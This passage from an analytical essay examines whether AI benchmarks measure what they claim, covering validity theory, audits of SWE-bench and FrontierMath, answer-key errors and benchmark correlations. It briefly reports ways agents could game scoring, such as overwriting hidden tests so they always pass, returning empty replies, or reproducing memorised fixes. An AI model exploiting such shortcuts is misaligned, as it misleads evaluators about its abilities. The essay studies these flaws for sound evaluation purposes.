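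A weakness of this approach is that a failed prediction can be explained in several ways. Suppose the top-scoring models do badly on reworded questions. The benchmark may not measure reasoning, reasoning in AI models may be sensitive to wording, or the experimenters may have reworded the questions badly. Cronbach and Meehl list all three kinds of explanation, and require anyone who changes the theory to test it on fresh data, so that researchers can't simply revise it to fit the failed result. This requirement helps less when the theory consists of a few loose expectations, because there is little to contradict. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's own laws were crude and its concepts correspondingly vague, and the theory of reasoning in AI models is much younger. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, an article in a psychology journal, argues for moving from nomological networks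 to pragmatic theories, which researchers would judge by how well they explain things.

The network also has to be public, since people with different theories will read the same evidence differently. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't. Experts have the same problem when they disagree about whether a useless recipe is harmful.

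### Validity as a property of interpretations

Cronbach and Meehl remarked that researchers validate a principle for making inferences from a test, not the test itself. Messick (1995) made this idea central to his theory in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. A score depends on the questions, the people taking the test and the setting, so the same test can support a conclusion about one group and not about another. Validity is therefore a property of how people interpret a score and act on it, and it can change with new evidence.

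This became the official view in American testing. The profession's 1999 standards, quoted in *Validity Evidence for Assessments* (Lane, 2023), also tie validity to the interpretations that a proposed use requires. Michael Kane, another testing theorist, turned the idea into a procedure in which the evaluator states each assumption between the score and the decision and looks for evidence for it.

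On this account, the evidence that a reasoning benchmark needs depends on who is using the score and for what. A law firm that wants a model to check contracts needs evidence that models with higher scores miss fewer faulty clauses. A scientist who wants to claim that one model reasons better than another needs evidence about how the models reach their answers, which a benchmark that meets the law firm's needs may not provide.

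Messick also held that the social consequences of using a score are evidence about its validity, provided they come from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose a regulator who wants to keep usable poison recipes off the market bans chatbot A for its 40% compliance rate and allows chatbot B. The bad result comes from counting compliance, so it is evidence against using the score this way. Some specialists objected that this makes the concept of validity cover too much. Messick replied that labels such as "competence" and "intelligence" already involved value judgments. The reply is convincing for "harm", because nobody can choose between the 40% and the 10% without deciding which outcomes matter.

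A more damaging objection is that if validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, an interpretation can be valid even when the thing supposedly measured does not exist. Chemists once believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston, and they interpreted some measurements as measurements of it. *The end of construct validity* points out that, under this definition, these interpretations were valid until chemists refuted the theory. Even the claim that a test measures nothing could be a highly valid interpretation of its scores.

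A follower of Messick can accept both results. A jury's verdict can be reasonable given the evidence and still be wrong, and "valid" might mean reasonable in that sense. But then we need another word for a test that actually measures what it is meant to measure.

### Validity as causation

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and a higher temperature makes the mercury expand. The definition doesn't mention evidence, uses or consequences, so a test can be valid before anyone has shown that it is, or invalid despite plenty of favourable evidence.

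Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute a test is meant to measure affects the scores, rather than how it correlates with other attributes. For a reasoning benchmark, researchers would have to show that AI models have an ability to reason, that they differ in this ability, and that these differences cause the differences in score. They could disable the parts of a model that seem to do the reasoning and see whether the score falls, or check whether a model that has only memorised similar problems scores just as well.

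The attribute a benchmark is meant to measure may not exist as a single thing. If models use unrelated mechanisms for logic puzzles, arithmetic and planning, then "reasoning" is a name for a collection of skills, and no single ability causes the total score. The benchmark would then be invalid as a measure of reasoning, even if the total were a very good guide to which model to buy. Hardly anyone can yet explain how an ability that broad would cause the scores. *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) also raises a philosophical difficulty, which is that tests can be valid in this causal sense only if some version of scientific realism is true. Roughly, this means that the unobservable things in scientific theories can really exist.

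The three accounts often recommend the same experiments, but they can reach different conclusions. For example, models with higher scores on a set of logic puzzles might miss fewer clauses in contracts, but researchers might then discover that the models solve the puzzles by recognising familiar patterns. For Messick, the law firm would have good support for using the score, but the scientist's claim about reasoning would be unsupported. For Borsboom and colleagues, the benchmark would not measure reasoning, however well it predicted performance on contracts. Cronbach and Meehl would let the developers rename the concept "pattern recognition", provided they made new predictions and tested them on new data.

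Messick's account is the most practical for someone who has to make a decision, because it focuses on evidence for that decision. But the causal question still matters to the law firm, because knowing why puzzle scores predict performance on contracts helps the firm foresee when they will stop doing so. If the correlation rests on familiar patterns, it may disappear when a client brings in an unusual contract or when developers start training their models on similar puzzles.

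### What the makers of 445 benchmarks defined

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark makers handle these questions. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to remove off-topic articles, which left 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Ulurmak and Kurban's figure of 16% for statistical testing comes from this review.

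The experts found a definition of the concept in 78.2% of the articles. They judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the articles defined their concept in a way that is widely agreed.

In 12.3% of the articles, the only method of choosing items was convenience sampling, which means taking them from whatever dataset is at hand. Another 27.0% combined it with other methods. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from it reveals little about how a model handles awkward numbers. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

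The review's percentages are less exact than their decimals suggest. On a check of 50 articles, GPT-4o mini had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 84%, so it probably discarded some articles that belonged in the review. Two experts independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so experts can evidently disagree about whether a definition is contested. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and everything since 2024.

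The review shows that in many cases a reader cannot tell from the article whether a benchmark measures something well. Branford and Kraft conclude from the review that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because the experts recorded what the articles reported, and a benchmark whose makers never defined their concept may still measure something well.

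Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the concept, state what the benchmark leaves out, and measure any components separately.
2. Measure only that concept. If the benchmark demands a strict answer format, for example, test separately whether models can produce the format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of any dataset you reuse, and compare results on the old and new versions.
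5. Prepare for models to have seen the items in training, for instance by keeping some items secret.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and report the uncertainty.
7. Analyse the models' errors to see whether they come from a lack of the ability in question or from something else.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the concept.

For concepts without an agreed definition, they suggest saying what does not count. Repeating a memorised answer, for instance, is not reasoning.

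Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its makers described it as a probe of "informal reasoning ability" and attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues wanted to know how much each contributes. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but want a clearer argument from anyone who treats the scores as evidence about logical reasoning. They reach different verdicts on two claims based on the same items, much as Messick would.

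### When a loose definition is good enough

Many AI researchers would reply that they can't wait for philosophers to agree about reasoning. If models score 20% on a varied set of hard problems one year and 80% the next, something has improved, whatever we call it. Wallach and colleagues have heard a similar argument, that current evaluations "kind of work", and answer that this is no longer enough now that AI systems are used in so many real settings. Their answer is good for evaluations involving medical advice or poisons, where someone will act on the score, but weaker for a researcher who only wants to know whether this year's model is better than last year's.

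The history of measurement partly supports starting without a finished definition, since the inventors of the thermometer and the intelligence test did not have one. Cronbach and Meehl observe that the idea of temperature began with the fact that some objects feel hotter than others. The expansion of mercury roughly matched what people felt, and the thermometer proved more consistent than their hands. Physicists worked out why the thermometer behaves as it does much later. Similarly, psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with schoolteachers' opinions of their pupils, and eventually trusted it enough to overrule the teachers.

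But later findings justified trust in the thermometer. Different observers got the same reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading each time. A loosely defined benchmark deserves more trust as similar findings accumulate, and less if models improve on it without improving at anything else. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly hold that benchmark scores remain useful evidence, provided that readers consider how well the benchmark represents the concept, whether models have seen the items, and how the evaluator ran the test.

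A loose definition matters least when all the plausible definitions lead to the same conclusion. An evaluator can often check this with little extra work by asking the experts for more detailed labels. If they mark each answer as a refusal, useless compliance or usable help, anyone can use the same data to calculate two harm rates, one counting all compliance and the other counting only usable help. When both rates fall from one version of a chatbot to the next, its developer can report progress without settling what "harmful" means. But if total compliance falls from 40% to 20% while usable help rises from 10% to 20%, the developer has to choose a definition before calling the new version safer.

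## Whether the tasks and scoring rules capture the concept

A benchmark can fail to measure a concept even when everyone agrees on the concept's definition. A model may be able to complete the tasks without the ability in question, or the scoring rule may mark good work as bad. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that rule out these failures. The paper is about benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, but the conditions make sense for any benchmark.

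Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the agent gets a positive score if and only if it solved the task. Each condition can fail in either direction. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list of numbers:

| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | A working program is still in the folder from an earlier run, and the agent copies it | The test computer has no programming language installed, so no program can run |
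| Outcome validity fails | The test uses only lists that are already in order, so a program that returns its input unchanged passes | The test calls a function named `sort_numbers`, a name missing from the instructions, so a correct program with another name fails |

Hardly any task strictly meets the condition of task validity, because an agent also needs other skills, such as reading English and saving a file in the right place. In practice, the benchmark's makers have to keep these demands easy enough that no agent with the target ability fails because of them.

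### An agent that did nothing

Zhu and colleagues turned the conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and added a part on reporting results. They based the checklist on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience, then applied it to ten of those benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers chose the ten for popularity and variety, so these counts don't describe benchmarks in general.

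τ-bench tests whether an agent can handle customers' requests under a company's rules. In its airline section, 38% of the requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scoring rule counted these tasks as solved if the agent left the booking database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. For another 2% of the airline tasks, the rule checked whether the reply contained a piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass by pasting in the whole database.

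In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work by overwriting the hidden test files with tests that always pass. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, ran each program on random inputs but varied only their values, not their size or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld instead understated performance, because some of its tasks used live websites that had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and made the best open agent's score there 28 points too low.

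Evaluators can catch many of these faults with simple tests. Zhu and colleagues recommend running an automatic solver that has the correct solutions, which should score 100%, and an agent that does nothing, which should score close to zero. They also recommend checking a trial run for odd patterns. For example, an agent that succeeds only on the hardest tasks has probably found a shortcut. When they applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of hacking skills, they found that it credited agents with one kind of attack if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the command never ran. This inflated success rates by 32.5 points, so anyone using the scores to decide whether a model is dangerous would have overestimated the danger.

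Some benchmark makers now check their own work against the list. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published scientific models. The paper goes through the list's three parts and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the benchmark's main gap.

### How SWE-bench Verified decides that code works

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, was for a time the standard coding test in announcements of new models. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report or feature request that programmers have since resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report or request, along with the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve it. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem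 is solved. The second set already passed on the old code and is run again to check that the change broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

SWE-bench Verified was carefully made by the standards of the field. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older version, and OpenAI removed those in which they had noticed faults. But by early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

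In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution need not have. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation` from the original programmer's solution, so a working solution without a function of that name failed. In another 26, the tests were too broad. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three problems in a mathematical function at once, and the task described only one of them while the tests covered all three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

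The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI selected them because a good model had struggled with them, and faulty tests are one cause of such struggles, so the rate is probably lower across the whole benchmark. The audit does establish that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity questions, used a similar sample. It checked questions on which at least half of the models had chosen the same answer and been marked wrong. It confirmed a mistake in the answer key for 23.8% of these questions and did not apply that rate to the rest. For 65.4% of the questions it checked, the key was right and the models' shared answer was wrong.

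Starting from failures also misses tests so lenient that wrong code passes, because the model succeeds and the task never enters the sample. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found passing but incorrect solutions for 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

### Models that remembered the fix

SWE-bench Verified uses tasks from public projects, so the projects' code, including the original fixes, can end up in models' training data. A model that has memorized a fix can pass the task without being able to solve it, which is a failure of task validity. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 prompt three other models for up to 15 turns per task, using whatever prompts drew out the most detail. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini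 3 Flash produced the new code and the line it belonged on.

GPT-5 had access to the correct fix while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed answers. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The cases show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

Memorisation also helps models pass the faulty tests. A programmer who has never seen the original fix cannot know that a hidden test requires a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 had memorised that the project introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Narrower tests give a larger advantage to models that have seen the answer, so among equally skilled models the benchmark favours the one that has memorised these projects best.

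OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Less than two months later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 93.9%, according to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. Even if the model solved all of the other 418 tasks, it must also have passed about 51 of the faulty ones.

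A model could pass some of the faulty tasks without having memorised the solutions. OpenAI called these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a very good model might still pass some by guessing a project's naming habits. Anthropic tested for memorisation by having a Claude model estimate the probability that each solution came from memory. Removing the suspicious tasks, between 8% and 15% of the total, cut Mythos Preview's lead over an earlier Claude model by at most 3.5 points, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for the gains. The lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13 points, so this is decent evidence that the newer model is better. It is much weaker evidence that the newer model could solve 93.9% of similar tasks it had not seen before, because the filter relied largely on copied code and comments, and a model can reproduce a memorised fix in different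 code.

### The replacement was faulty too

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, in place of SWE-bench Verified. A day later, a programmer on the forum LessWrong published an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks under the title *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. Because the sample was random, the audit could reveal lenient tests as well as strict ones, and it found many that barely checked the function the task asked for. One test accepted only wrong code. It checked a function that should return "true" when a number "is not one of" the numbers in a list, but it required "false" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4.

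OpenAI withdrew its recommendation later in the year, after doing its own audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By the time of the audit, scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to name lenient tests as a task's main fault. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

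Models could still pass some of the tasks this audit classed as broken. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones account for at most 70 points of the best model's 80.3% score, and at least 10 points came from broken tasks. Strict tests lower a score and lenient ones raise it, so nobody can correct the total without knowing the mix of strict and lenient tests.

The LessWrong audit reached the same verdict as OpenAI months earlier, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's history of changes. This independent support matters because OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the benchmark gone. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent got just 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro in a comparison by Artificial Analysis, and between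 64 and 84 on the other tests.

Both benchmarks use tests written by programmers who wanted to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks and tests specifically for evaluating models. That would cost more, and passing the tests would still not show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

### What a wrong answer key does to a score

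Errors in the answer key can distort scores even on questions with one short answer, which look safer than hidden tests. If 6% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. These errors matter far more for interpreting a strong model's failures than for its overall score. If a model scores 92% on this benchmark, up to three quarters of the 8% of answers marked wrong may be correct. A model that scores 97% must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least half of the questions with faulty keys.

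The error rate can be much higher than 6% without the benchmark's makers knowing. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, originally estimated that 7% of its problems were faulty, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026, after a full audit, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which left 338. If all of those errors had made the answer key wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set of the new version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). All the models scored higher on the new version, but their order hardly changed.

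Medical questions show a similar pattern. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models, used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys of 612 questions. Most were questions on which the top models disagreed or all twelve had failed, but 60 were chosen at random from those all twelve had answered correctly. Opus 5.5 was not told which questions were which and did not see the models' answers. A second reviewer then had to defend the published key against every objection. The objection held for 125 questions, and removing those questions raised every model's score by two or three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two tied models separated by 0.3 points. No physician has confirmed the 125 objections, and Opus 5.5 may make some of the same mistakes as the models whose scores rose.

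Audits that change the answer keys run a bigger risk of this kind. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On average, models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose text or key had been wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but they could see how often leading models disagreed with a key, and models suggested some of the corrections. Part of the gain may therefore come from changes to the keys that favoured the answers models tend to give.

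Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, find suspicious keys from the pattern of answers alone. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions and fitted a curve to each question:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a model's answer matches the key. θ is the model's general ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so P runs from c for the weakest models to d for the strongest. If the key is right, d should be close to 1, even for a hard question. If the key is wrong, the strongest models should match it least. Land and Bikel therefore fit each question twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flag the question if the second fit is better. GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models,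 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious keys to be wrong. In one, the preferred answer about business etiquette in Japan included the false claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. If all strong models shared an error, however, both the method and the GPT-5.4 check would wrongly count a correct key as faulty.

Many of the errors came from earlier benchmarks, whose questions benchmark makers reuse. Mistakes in GSM8K's school mathematics problems, for example, reappeared in later collections. Wrong answer keys can also reveal that a model has learned the benchmark. Land and Bikel looked at reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, while its peers averaged 38%. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it towards them. In either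 case its score overstates its judgement, and the faulty keys do distort the ranking here.

### When every failure counts the same

A safety benchmark with sound tasks and perfect labels can still lose important information about how severe the failures are when it adds up the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the counts as indicating trends.

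Suppose one health chatbot leaves out minor advice in 6 of 100 answers, and another recommends a lethal dose in 2 of 100. On a pass/fail benchmark they score 94% and 98%, so the second looks safer. But the first is preferable if a lethal dose is more than three times as bad as a minor omission. People may disagree about the exact weights, but any reasonable choice would meet that condition.

Safety engineers usually define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, and a failure rate on a benchmark is not a likelihood either. It depends on how many prompts of each kind the makers wrote. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, complied with 2.2% of the requests about self-harm in one benchmark and 15.2% of those for sexual content. About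 0.05% of real requests concerned self-harm and 5.9% sexual content. The products are about 1 in 90,000 requests for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a figure for sexual content that is several times lower, which does not follow from its own formula.)

By this estimate, harmful replies about sexual content are about 800 times as common as harmful replies about self-harm, so self-harm is the bigger problem only if its average harmful reply does more than 800 times as much damage. However, the estimate counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, including a kind reply that gives a suicidal person a helpline number.

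Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark that accounts for severity. It tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They took four levels of urgency from a clinical assessment and had experts assign them weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the OpenAI and Anthropic models each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mostly because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate could help a health authority decide which company to contact first, but it would be a poor guide for a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

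## Whether scores agree with related measures and differ from unrelated ones

A benchmark can have sound tasks and a correct answer key and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Evaluators can look for signs of this by giving the same models other tests. If a benchmark measures honesty, models that do well on it should also do well on other honesty tests, and their scores on it should correlate much less with their arithmetic scores.

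A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it doesn't agree strongly with tests of different concepts. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a new test needs evidence of both before anyone uses it to explore the wider network of relations that Cronbach and Meehl had described.

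### Separating the concept from the method

A score depends on the method of measurement as well as on the concept being measured. Campbell and Fiske cite 1920 ratings of teachers in which intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, presumably because raters who liked a teacher gave high marks for everything. Researchers can detect this effect only by measuring at least two concepts with at least two methods and correlating all the results with one another.

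Suppose researchers test 50 chatbots for honesty and politeness. They measure each with a multiple-choice questionnaire, and again by having an LLM judge read the chatbots' conversations. They get these correlations:

| | Honesty, questionnaire | Politeness, questionnaire | Honesty, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, questionnaire | 0.70 | | |
| Honesty, conversations | 0.35 | 0.20 | |
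| Politeness, conversations | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The two measures of honesty correlate at 0.35, and the two measures of politeness at 0.40. Campbell and Fiske want these convergent correlations to be clearly above zero, and higher than the correlations between different concepts measured by different methods (0.20 and 0.15). The invented data pass both checks. But the convergent correlations should also be higher than those between different concepts measured by the same method, and here the data fail badly, at 0.70 for the questionnaires and 0.65 for the conversations. A researcher with only the questionnaires would conclude that honest chatbots are polite. More likely, some chatbots pick the nice-sounding option whatever the question is about. (With three or more concepts, Campbell and Fiske would also check that the concepts relate to one another in the same pattern under each method.)

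Real data can look worse. In a 1934 study that they reanalysed, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test of the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at 0.13.

Too much agreement with other tests can also discredit a test. Three parts of a social intelligence test correlated 0.28 on average with each other but 0.36 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so social intelligence did not look like a separate ability. Evidence that a test differs from others applies only to the tests it was compared with. A test of social poise may differ clearly from a test of artistic interests and still measure leadership.

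Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods, and validity as agreement between very different ones. By that standard, agreement between two multiple-choice honesty benchmarks shows little more than reliability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares two less similar methods, models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of their behaviour. It uses human raters because LLM judges might share biases with the models they rate.

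Random error weakens the correlations in all such comparisons. If two benchmarks measure exactly the same ability but each has a reliability of 0.6, we should expect them to correlate at only 0.6. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise the original rules for ignoring this error and for lacking formal significance tests. Their updated version estimates each trait from several indicators to correct for the error.

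### 53 models on 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 about capabilities and 39 about safety. The open models had between half a billion and 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The closed models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none of the strongest models of late 2026.

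AI benchmarks do not come in matched sets like the one in the table, and hardly any have been validated well enough to serve as a standard for the others. Desai and colleagues therefore sorted them into 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal and bias, according to what their makers said they measured. This took some judgement, as when they put both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety" dataset under "safety detection".

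They then discarded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored so close to the median that the rankings meant little. On the other four, the rankings of three models differed from those in an earlier study, apparently because the scores depended on whether a model had used the right answer format. For one of these, the prompt told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

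The researchers calculated a rank correlation for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

A ranking doesn't show which questions a model got right, so they also compared individual answers on the 37 benchmarks with simple right-or-wrong scoring. For this they used item response theory, the branch of psychometrics from which Land and Bikel took their curves for finding wrong answer keys. The curve here is simpler, with only the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

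P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Desai and colleagues fitted this curve twice to each pair of benchmarks, using 80% of the answers. One version gave each model a single ability, θ, for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate θ for each. They then used each version to predict the remaining answers and scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities hardly improve the AUC, one ability describes the pair of benchmarks about as well as two do.

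### Which concepts came apart

Safety benchmarks of the same concept agreed with one another much less than capability benchmarks did, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative, so a buyer may learn almost nothing about a model's rank on one bias benchmark from its rank on another. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old, weak models do not explain it.

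Capability benchmarks agreed well, but they agreed just as well when they were supposed to measure different things. Leaving out summarisation, which did stand apart, two benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more strongly on average than two benchmarks of different capabilities. The comparison of individual answers gave a similar result:

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
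|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating abilities as separate helped less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. So when a company publishes both a reasoning score and a knowledge score, its customers learn little more about how its model ranks than they would from one of them.

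The test setup may have contributed to this. The researchers capped answers to multiple-choice questions at five tokens, a few words at most, so a model generally had no room to write out its working. This may have made reasoning questions depend more on recall than they would in normal use.

Refusal and over-refusal were the clearest exception. Refusal benchmarks consist of dangerous requests. Over-refusal benchmarks consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and a model does well by answering them. They are meant to catch excessive caution, which refusal benchmarks reward. The average correlation between the two was −0.42, so models that were better at refusing dangerous requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. Treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions more than it did for any other combination of concepts.

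A developer needs both kinds of benchmark, but they don't necessarily measure unrelated traits, because a single disposition, caution, would raise one score and lower the other. A curve with one θ cannot represent that, since a higher θ always makes success more likely. Desai and colleagues note the problem and reverse the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores before comparing those benchmarks with capability benchmarks, but they don't describe doing so for refusal. Part of the 0.062 may therefore come from caution's opposite effects on the two scores.

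### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one example, the passage says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. It can choose John, Maria, or "not answerable", which is correct because the passage doesn't say. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype about men, or it may have failed to recognize that the passage doesn't give the answer, and either mistake lowers its accuracy by the same amount.

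Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy is more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. Their "relabelling statistic" is its average absolute correlation with the reasoning benchmarks minus its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The statistic was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than a bias test. The statistic is not positive for every safety benchmark. For OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, it was −0.52 or lower for each of the three capabilities they tried.

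I would put less weight on BBQ's comparison with other bias benchmarks, though. Those benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that BBQ could hardly have matched them all, whatever it measured.

Another possible explanation is that BBQ also includes questions that supply the missing information, for instance by mentioning which of the two people lifts heavy weights, so the model only has to read carefully. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both types of question. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had examined them separately in older chat models. Scores on the questions with full information correlated at 0.77 with general capability, while scores on the ambiguous ones correlated at −0.37. This suggests that overall accuracy correlates with reasoning more because of the questions with full information than because of ambiguous ones like the Maria and John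 puzzle. Splitting the newer data in the same way would show whether this is correct.

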